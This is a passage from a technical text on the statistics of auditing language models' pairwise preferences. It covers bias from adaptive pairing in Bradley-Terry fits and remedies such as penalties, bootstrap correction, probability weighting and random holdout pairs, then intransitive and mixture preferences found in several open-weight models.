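Adaptive pairing stretches Bradley-Terry scores even though the fit takes no account of how the program chose the pairs. Hamilton and Tawn explain this by splitting the probability of the whole data set into two factors:

P(data) = P(answers, given the pairs) × P(pairs, given earlier answers).

The likelihood of adaptively collected data is the probability of the answers given the pairs compared, multiplied by the probability of selecting those pairs given the earlier answers. The selection program uses the earlier answers but not the true scores, so the second factor doesn't depend on the scores and maximum likelihood can ignore it. The estimates can still be biased, because bias is the average error over all the data sets a design could have produced, and adaptive pairing produces extreme data sets more often than non-adaptive pairing does.

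Deciding when to stop based on the results can bias an estimate. One auditor plans four calls and sees one win. Another keeps making calls until the first win, which comes on the fourth call. Both estimate a win rate of 25%, but only the second auditor's method is biased.

A Bayesian posterior depends on the data only through the likelihood, so it doesn't depend on the selection rule. Suppose an auditor tests an item once and tests it again only if it wins. With a uniform prior on the win rate, the posterior mean is 0.33 after a loss, 0.5 after a win and a loss, and 0.75 after two wins. If the true rates of many items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these estimates need no correction. Among items with a posterior mean of 0.75, for example, the true rates average 0.75. But if the auditor repeated the procedure many times on an item with a true rate of 0.5, the posterior mean would average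 0.48. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, caution that a purely Bayesian approach can perform poorly when judged over such repetitions, with the true rate fixed. The approach also needs a suitable prior, especially when each item has few calls.

### Penalties

A penalty on extreme scores often works like a prior. Hamilton and Tawn tested four penalties in simulations that combined each of two pairing rules (random and Swiss) with each of three distributions of true scores (normal, two-peaked and skewed).

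All four penalties worked with random pairs, but only the α-adjustment reduced the bias effectively under Swiss pairing. With this adjustment, the fitted scores had about the right standard deviation, and only a few of the highest and lowest scores were still too extreme.

The penalties differed in the same way when Bramley and Vitello had examiners compare GCSE essays. The last three columns show the standard deviation of the fitted scores.

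| Penalty | How it works | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's method | Uses the information matrix to remove the largest part of the usual small-sample bias | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment, ε = 0.3 | Moves an item's number of wins towards half its comparisons | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item | Adds a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against an imaginary average item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
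| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | Adds a small fraction of a win and of a loss against every other item | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | The same, but stronger | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The ε-adjustment, the most common penalty in this field, depends on an item's observed share of wins. Adaptive pairing keeps that share near one half even for strong items, because it matches them with strong opponents. If a strong item wins 12 of 20 comparisons, the ε-adjustment subtracts only 0.06 of a win. The α-adjustment instead uses the item's Borda score under the fitted model, which is its average chance of beating another item. If that score is 0.9, the α-adjustment subtracts 0.24 of a win.

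The right value of α depends on the comparison design and on how widely the true scores are spread, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. On the essays, 0.3 was too weak for the adaptive pairs, and 0.5 seemed too strong for the random ones.

### Simulating the bias and subtracting it

Hamilton and Tawn therefore propose a bootstrap correction, which estimates the bias by simulating the audit:

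1. Fit scores to the real answers.
2. Treat those scores as the truth and simulate a new audit with the same pairing rule. For Swiss pairing, keep the real first round, because chance alone determined its pairs.
3. Fit scores to the simulated answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forty times, then average each item's simulated scores.
5. Subtract the amount by which this average exceeds the original score.

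For example, if an item has a fitted score of 3.0 and its simulated scores average 3.6, the estimated bias is 0.6 and the corrected score is 2.4.

In 100 simulated assessments for each of the six combinations, the correction brought the bias close to zero in all six, whichever penalty was used for the original fit. It also substantially reduced the average error under Swiss pairing, but offered little advantage over a penalty when pairs were random.

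The correction takes computing time but no extra calls to the language model. With forty simulations, the random error in the estimated bias is about a sixth of the score's standard error. The spread of the simulated scores also provides confidence intervals.

However, the auditor needs the exact selection program. Hamilton and Tawn could not correct the real essay scores this way because the adaptive tool's specifications were unavailable. The simulation also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that answers are independent. If the real audit repeated fixed prompts at temperature 0, a simulation with fresh random answers would underestimate the effect of luck in the early answers.

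### Weighting answers by the chance of asking

Bias from early luck shrinks as the number of calls grows, but if no set of scores fits all the preferences, adaptive pairing also causes an error that more calls don't reduce. Suppose a language model picks A over B in 60% of calls, B over C in 60%, and A over C in 50%. With equal numbers of calls for each pair, a Bradley-Terry fit puts A first, 0.13 ahead of B. With 100 calls comparing A and B, 300 comparing A and C, and 800 comparing B and C, the fit puts B first, 0.15 ahead of A. More calls in the same proportions would not change that order.

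Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the uneven choice of pairs by dividing each answer's contribution to the fit by the probability with which the program chose its pair. Answers about rarely chosen pairs then count for more, and the fit estimates the scores that querying every pair equally often would give. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes using such weights to rank language models by users' votes.

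Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, tested what happens without the weights. They ranked ten language models using 10,000 votes per run, simulated by a reward model. After a start-up phase, they chose one pair in ten at random and the rest with a selection rule. The table shows how often nominal 90% confidence intervals contained the true score difference for the worst-covered of the 45 pairs of models.

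| Selection rule | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs among the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Pairs with close scores | 50% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| A variant of its 2025 rule, favouring the top 30% | 72% | 88% |

The rule that favors pairs with close scores most resembles a preference audit, and its intervals failed badly without weights. The 2024 rule did well without weights because it chooses pairs almost uniformly, but that also limits how many votes it can save. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, estimating the Bradley-Terry scores to a set precision took 17,200 votes with random pairs and 16,400 with the adaptive rule, or 5% fewer.

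### What the weights cost

Weighting can't correct for a pair that the program had no chance of choosing, so the auditor has to mix in random pairs and record the probability of every choice. The random share can't shrink to zero over time, either. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of choosing a pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its preference probability can improve at the usual rate. Jayasinghe and colleagues' convergence proof also requires the program to keep selecting every pair.

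Small probabilities produce large weights, which make the estimates erratic. Suppose an item has a true win rate of 0.5. The program tests it once, then tests it again with probability 0.9 after a win and 0.1 after a loss. The table compares four ways to estimate the win rate. "Unlucky start" means that the item loses the first test, gets the unlikely second test and wins it.

| Estimator | Estimate after an unlucky start | Average over all outcomes | Root mean squared error |
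|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share of wins | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Augmented weighting | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Augmented and adaptively weighted | 1.32 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Inverse-probability weighting counts the win in the unlikely second test ten times and divides by the two planned tests, which gives an impossible win rate of 500%. Augmented weighting starts from a prediction, here 0.5, and applies the weight only to the difference between the answer and that prediction. Hadad and colleagues add adaptive weights that make unlikely tests count for less. The simplest version, used here, weights each test by the square root of its probability. This introduces some bias in small samples but makes the estimate more stable.

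In simulations with three options, Hadad and colleagues' adaptive weights gave confidence intervals with roughly correct coverage, but the plain average often had a smaller mean squared error. Nie and colleagues found a larger increase in error with ordinary inverse-probability weighting. In their tests with two or five options and 8 to 40 samples, its mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain average.

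*Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) divides each answer's contribution to a fit such as Bradley-Terry by the square root of its selection probability. In the paper's simulations of a similar model, confidence regions from unweighted maximum likelihood covered the truth too rarely, and more data didn't help. The weighted regions were reliable. However, the theory requires the model to be correct, so square-root weights don't solve the problem of preferences that a Bradley-Terry model can't fit.

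The full weights would make the scores much less precise in the audit of 200 items. If the auditor spends 80% of 39,800 calls on the 1,990 pairs with the closest scores and 20% on random pairs, an answer about any other pair counts 41 times as much as an answer about one of the closest pairs. With square-root weights, the ratio is 6.4. By a rough calculation, the fully weighted scores are about as precise as scores from 10,000 random calls, and 7,960 of the auditor's calls are already random.

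Sargent and colleagues used predictions from language model judges to lower the mean squared error by 30% to 36% compared with weighting alone. They added up the predicted answers for all pairs, then used the real answers to correct the predictions' errors. Unlike pseudolabels, these predictions can add information because they come from other models. A preference auditor could try predictions from a cheaper model in the same family.

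### Reserving a fifth of the calls for random pairs

The random calls can also serve as a test set. In the audit of 200 items, 20% of the budget covers 3,980 random pairs in both presentation orders, and each item appears in about 80 of these calls. The auditor fits scores to the other 31,840 calls and checks how well they predict the reserved answers. If the scores are spread evenly over six units and the answers are independent, this provides three things:

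- **Held-out accuracy** to within about one percentage point, on pairs that the selection rule didn't influence.
- **A correction for stretching.** The auditor finds the single factor by which to multiply all the fitted gaps so that they best predict the reserved answers. The margin of error is about 4%. If the adaptive scores are three times too wide, the factor will be close to one third.
- **A second estimate of reliability.** Scores fitted to the random calls alone have a standard error of about 0.31, which corresponds to a scale separation reliability of about 0.97, without inflation from adaptive pairing.

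The common factor can't repair gaps that luck has stretched unevenly.

Leaving the reserved calls out of the published scores raises the standard errors by about 12%. The auditor can avoid most of this increase by testing the scores on the reserved calls first and then refitting them to all the calls, as long as the report makes clear that the accuracy figure applies to the earlier fit. Even if an adaptive call is as informative as two random ones, the standard errors are then only about 5% higher than if no calls had been reserved. In the best case for adaptive pairing, reserving calls raises the share of misordered pairs from about 1.8% to 1.9% with refitting, or to 2.1% without it.

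A smaller audit can still detect serious stretching. With 2,000 calls in total, 400 random ones estimate the correction factor to within about 20%.

### Separate answers for choosing and estimating

Another remedy is to keep the answers that guide the selection out of the estimates. Nie and colleagues describe a version in which the program takes two samples at every step, uses one to decide what to test next, and saves the other for the estimate. Chance errors in the first sample don't affect the second, so the selection causes no bias.

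The estimate then uses only half the answers, which raises its standard error by 41%. In Nie and colleagues' small tests, this removed the bias but made the mean squared error 1% to 35% higher than that of the ordinary average. Their own method, conditional maximum likelihood, uses all the data and adjusts for the sequence of choices. It left at most 18% of the bias and reduced the mean squared error in every test, by 1% to 60%. But it requires knowing the exact selection rule and adding random noise to every choice, so an auditor can't apply it to an ordinary adaptive audit afterwards.

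Splitting loses much less precision if the audit has only two stages. The auditor uses rough scores from a screening round of 2,000 calls to choose all the remaining pairs before the second stage begins. Fitting the final scores only to the other 37,800 calls removes the selection bias and raises the standard errors by less than 3%. At temperature 0, the two stages need different prompts, because a repeated prompt would produce the same chance errors in both.

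The table compares what each remedy protects and what it costs in the audit of 200 items.

| Remedy | Order | Scores | Reliability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-adjustment | Little effect | Less stretched, but α is partly a guess | Less inflated | No extra calls |
| Bootstrap correction | Little effect | Corrected item by item if the model holds | Better error bars | Computing time and the exact selection rule |
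| Inverse-probability weighting | Protected if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong | Same target as equal numbers of calls, but early luck can remain | Valid error bars in large samples | Standard errors about twice those from 39,800 random calls |
| Random test pairs | Tested, not corrected | Common stretch corrected | Independent check | Standard errors 5% to 12% higher |
| Separate answers | No selection bias if the model holds | No selection bias if the model holds | No inflation from selection | Standard errors 3% higher with a screening round, 41% with paired samples |

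An auditor who can plan the audit could combine the two safeguards that need the fewest calls, using 2,000 calls for screening, 29,840 for pairs chosen from the screening results and 7,960 for random pairs. If the scores predict the random pairs much worse than the chosen ones after allowing for how close each pair is, the Bradley-Terry model probably fits the preferences poorly. In that case, scores fitted to the random pairs alone are safer to publish.

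## When no single order fits the model's answers

A Bradley-Terry fit returns a ranking even when no single order fits the answers. If a language model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the fit still puts one of the three first, and which one may depend on how often the auditor asked about each pair.

### Degrees of transitivity

Take any three items for which pᵢⱼ and pⱼₖ are both at least one half. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, list three standard conditions:

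- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** pᵢₖ is at least one half.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** pᵢₖ is at least the smaller of pᵢⱼ and pⱼₖ.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** pᵢₖ is at least the larger of pᵢⱼ and pⱼₖ.

Weak transitivity guarantees an order, possibly with ties, in which the higher item wins at least half of its calls against any lower one. A cycle violates weak transitivity. Strong transitivity also requires that a preference never weaken as the items move further apart in the order.

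The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because any two of the three probabilities determine the third. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives the formula:

pᵢₖ = pᵢⱼpⱼₖ / (1 + 2pᵢⱼpⱼₖ − pᵢⱼ − pⱼₖ).

If A beats B in 80% of calls and B beats C in 80%, A has to beat C in 94%.

A Thurstone model guarantees strong transitivity only if all items have the same variance. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. B then beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time, because A's utility varies so much. With separate variances, the model guarantees only moderate transitivity.

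*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) points out that cycles can arise when items have several aspects and different aspects matter most in different comparisons. For example, a language model might compare one pair of policies by cost and another pair by fairness.

### A test for a single noisy order

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (September 2026) tested whether one order plus noise can explain a language model's choices. Seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did four tasks, choosing which of two US cities has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which of two people should die when a runaway car must hit one of them. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large experiment on people's moral choices. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared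 all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both presentation orders.

The test has four steps:

1. Calculate every item's Borda score.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the preference probability from the gap between two Borda scores. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls as the gap grows.
3. Simulate 1,000 data sets from this curve, with the same number of calls per pair as the real data.
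4. In the real and simulated data, measure how far each trio falls short of strong transitivity, and average the shortfalls.

If the real average is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, sampling noise around a single order is an unlikely explanation. (Using Borda gaps in place of score gaps is an approximation, which the authors derive for scores that lie close together.)

The test rejected a single order in nearly all cases. Chawla and colleagues then repeated it separately for each combination of wording and presentation order, and all 27 model-task pairs that they list still failed at the 5% level in every condition. The violations varied widely in size. The typical excess shortfall was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

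The test rules out less than the paper suggests. Chawla and colleagues write that all Thurstone models satisfy strong transitivity, but the version that Mazeika and colleagues use does not, because it gives every item its own variance. A model with a single order could therefore also fail the test if its answers were more erratic for some items than for others. Unequal variances can't explain true cycles, though, such as the one in GPT-OSS 20B's answers. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

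### Several orders in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model switches between several orders, each consistent. Suppose it ranks three items ABC in a third of calls, BCA in a third and CAB in a third. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of calls. Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in 1785.

Their mixture model has up to five components. Component k accounts for a share πₖ of calls and has its own Bradley-Terry scores and its own share of random choices. The preference probability is the weighted average

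pᵢⱼ = Σₖ πₖ pᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾.

They summarise a fit by its effective number of components, which is the exponential of the entropy of the components' shares. A single component gives 1, and two equal components give 2. People's own votes on the Moral Machine dilemmas split into components of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives 2.57. The preference in the largest component is to protect children and pregnant women, and in the second it is to protect law-abiding people of high status.

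| Language model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

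*The fitting algorithm did not converge properly.

One component was enough in eight of the 28 cases, but most of these eight also failed the transitivity test. For instance, Gemma 3 12B's answers about half-lives had an excess shortfall of 4 percentage points. Something other than a mixture must be causing these violations, possibly unequal variances.

Several components also appear in factual tasks, so they don't always mean that a model has several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two components that together account for 41% of calls, and 41st in the largest component. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as persistent confusion about particular items.

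To check that the extra components weren't just fitting noise, they held out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases, the mixture predicted these answers at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. The gains were small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though many of those fits used two or more components. A fit with several components is therefore weak evidence against a single order unless it also improves prediction.

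In tests on simulated data, the method recovered the true components well when there were up to about four, and less well when there were five. So values near 4.9 may mean only that the fit used every component available. The method also can't distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated across items, and nobody has yet checked the components against the models' reasoning or activations.

### Why one utility function can still predict well

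Mazeika and colleagues drew almost the opposite conclusion from 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. More capable models chose more decisively, a single utility function predicted more of their held-out choices, and cycles were rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled trios formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that answers by coin toss.

Both findings can be true because Chawla and colleagues look at the choice probabilities, while accuracy and cycle counts depend only on which item wins each pair more often. Suppose a language model ranks three items ABC in 70% of calls and CAB in the rest. A always beats B but beats C only 70% of the time, which violates strong transitivity. The order ABC still predicts the majority choice in all three pairs, so it has perfect accuracy and there is no cycle. The same holds whenever one order accounts for more than half of all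 calls, because the other orders can change the probabilities but not the majority choices.

The items and models also differed. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes are so varied that many pairs have an obvious winner, and their largest models are far bigger than any that Chawla and colleagues tested. Gemma 4 31B needed three components for jokes, though, so model size isn't the whole explanation. Even a low cycle rate can mean many cycles, because 500 outcomes form 20.7 million trios, and 1% of those would be about 207,000.

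Mazeika and colleagues' result is good evidence that a utility function summarises most of a large model's majority choices. It is weaker evidence that the distances between utilities mean what the Thurstone model assumes, and exchange rates depend on those distances.

### Scores that depend on the choice of pairs

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry fit finds the scores that minimise a weighted average, over pairs, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities. Each pair is weighted by how often the auditor asked about it. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, some set of scores makes the divergence zero for every pair, and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, no scores match every pair exactly, and the weights affect which pairs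 the fit matches most closely.

Suppose a language model picks A over B with probability 0.8, B over C with 0.8, and C over A with 0.6. The table shows the fitted scores when the auditor asks about A and C more or less often than about each of the other two pairs.

| Calls on A–C per call on each other pair | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Fitted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
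| 0 | 1.39 | 0 | −1.39 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

With equal sampling, the order is A, B, C. If the auditor asks about A and C w times as often as about each other pair, A wins 0.8 + 0.4w of every 1 + w calls, which is more than half only if w is below 3. Above 3, the order reverses to C, B, A, although the model's preferences haven't changed.

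An adaptive audit can easily cross this threshold. A sequential test at the 5% level needs about 16 calls to settle a pair when the model chooses the preferred option with probability 0.8, and about 149 calls when that probability is 0.6. An auditor who stops asking about each pair once its winner is clear will therefore ask about A and C nine times as often as about the other pairs. The auditor will probably identify the right winner in all three pairs, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same calls will rank C first.

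A fit can be misleading even when there is no cycle and sampling is equal. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B and C in 60% of calls each, and B beats C in 88%. A wins both of its comparisons, but the fit ranks B first because B beats C by a large margin.

More calls don't solve the problem. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues fitted scores to 131,072 comparisons. The fitted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when a Bradley-Terry model had generated the answers, and by 6.6 points when it had not. By contrast, the preference probability of a single pair doesn't depend on how often the auditor asks about other pairs. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses this to argue for training language models on pairwise preferences instead of fitted scores.

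### How close pairs hide cycles and mixtures

A program that pairs items with similar scores may never detect the cycle in the example. If it starts with A against B and B against C, the fit puts A and C 2.8 units apart. In the audit of 200 items spread over six units, that is about 92 places, so the program is unlikely to compare them. Its scores fit the answers it has collected perfectly, but they predict that A would beat C 94% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

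Mixtures are just as hard to detect. Suppose a language model puts one item, X, first in 60% of calls and last in the other 40%, while the other 199 items follow a Bradley-Terry model. X then wins 60% of calls against every other item. Random pairs place X about 78th, because an ordinary item at that rank would have the same Borda score. A program that pairs items with similar scores will slowly move X towards first place, because X keeps winning 60% of its calls against opponents with similar fitted scores.

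A win rate of 60% against a close neighbour looks normal, so the problem shows up only in distant pairs. The scores from random pairs predict that X will beat the lowest-ranked item 98% of the time, but it wins only 60%. This is another reason to reserve some calls for random pairs.

Checking only the trios that an adaptive program happens to complete has the same weakness, because most of them consist of items with similar scores. Jee and Shaw compare the share of cycles among such trios with the share in two simulations on the same pairs, one that answers by coin toss and one that follows the fitted Bradley-Terry model. This comparison shows whether noise could explain the observed cycles, but not how common cycles are among items with very different scores.

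### Reporting more than one order

The simplest remedy is to publish Borda scores and state which opponents they average over. In the example, uniform averages give A 0.6, B 0.5 and C 0.4, regardless of how many calls each pair received. The auditor has to calculate each pair's win rate first and then average across pairs, because pooling all calls would reverse the order at the same threshold as the Bradley-Terry fit. In the audit of 200 items, asking about every pair in both orders gives an item in the middle of the ranking a standard error of about 0.02, or four places. The scores still depend on which items are on the list.

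HodgeRank also measures how much of the data a ranking leaves out. It converts each pair's preference probability to log-odds and uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best match them. The remainder is the cyclic part, in which preferences form loops. In the example, the log-odds are 1.39 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A, which add up to 3.18 around the loop. With equal weights, HodgeRank assigns a third of this, 1.06, to each pair as the cyclic part. The resulting scores for A, B and C are 0.33, 0 and −0.33. They account for only 16% of the squared log-odds, so a published order of A, B, C would omit the other 84%.

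The auditor can choose HodgeRank's weights instead of letting the selection rule set them. If each pair is weighted by its number of calls, the order in the example again reverses, this time when the pair A and C gets more than 3.4 times as many calls as each of the other pairs.

Noise alone also produces a cyclic part, so its measured size must be compared with what noise would produce. Xing applied the method to people's Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models, using 74 pairs of models with at least 100 votes each. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations without real cycles. A difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.008), but a single ranking captured almost all of the pattern. The website had chosen which models to pair, and pooling votes from many people and prompts can itself create cycles.

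A mixture model gives the fullest description if its assumptions hold, but pairwise answers often can't determine the mixture. A language model that ranks three items ABC half the time and CBA the other half chooses each item in half of its comparisons. So does one that alternates between BAC and CAB, or one that tosses a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when annotators have different preferences, identifying the mixture requires rankings of at least three items. An auditor could therefore ask the language model to rank some trios in a single call. Chawla and colleagues instead fit mixtures by assuming that every component follows a noisy Bradley-Terry model.

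Some cycles are too strong for any mixture of consistent orders to explain. A single order can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture their probabilities add up to at most 2. In the example they add up to 2.2. For such data, *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) models the table of probabilities directly, assuming only that it has approximately low rank. The model predicted matches in the video game StarCraft II, where cycles are common, better than transitive models did, but it doesn't produce a ranking.

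Finally, the auditor can report the cycles. A raw count is a poor measure, because near-ties easily form cycles by chance, and Okahara and colleagues note that the count need not rise as preferences move further from a consistent order. Their model estimates the probability that the preferences satisfy each level of transitivity. It also produces a graph of the preferences that the data support, which can contain cycles, and limits the expected share of preferences shown in the wrong direction.

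For a language model, using a subset of the items makes this practical. The 3,800-call check for stretched scores compares every pair among 20 items, so it also covers all three pairs in each of the 1,140 trios those items form. If the auditor draws the 20 items from the whole range of the ranking, these trios include the distant pairs that an adaptive program would skip.
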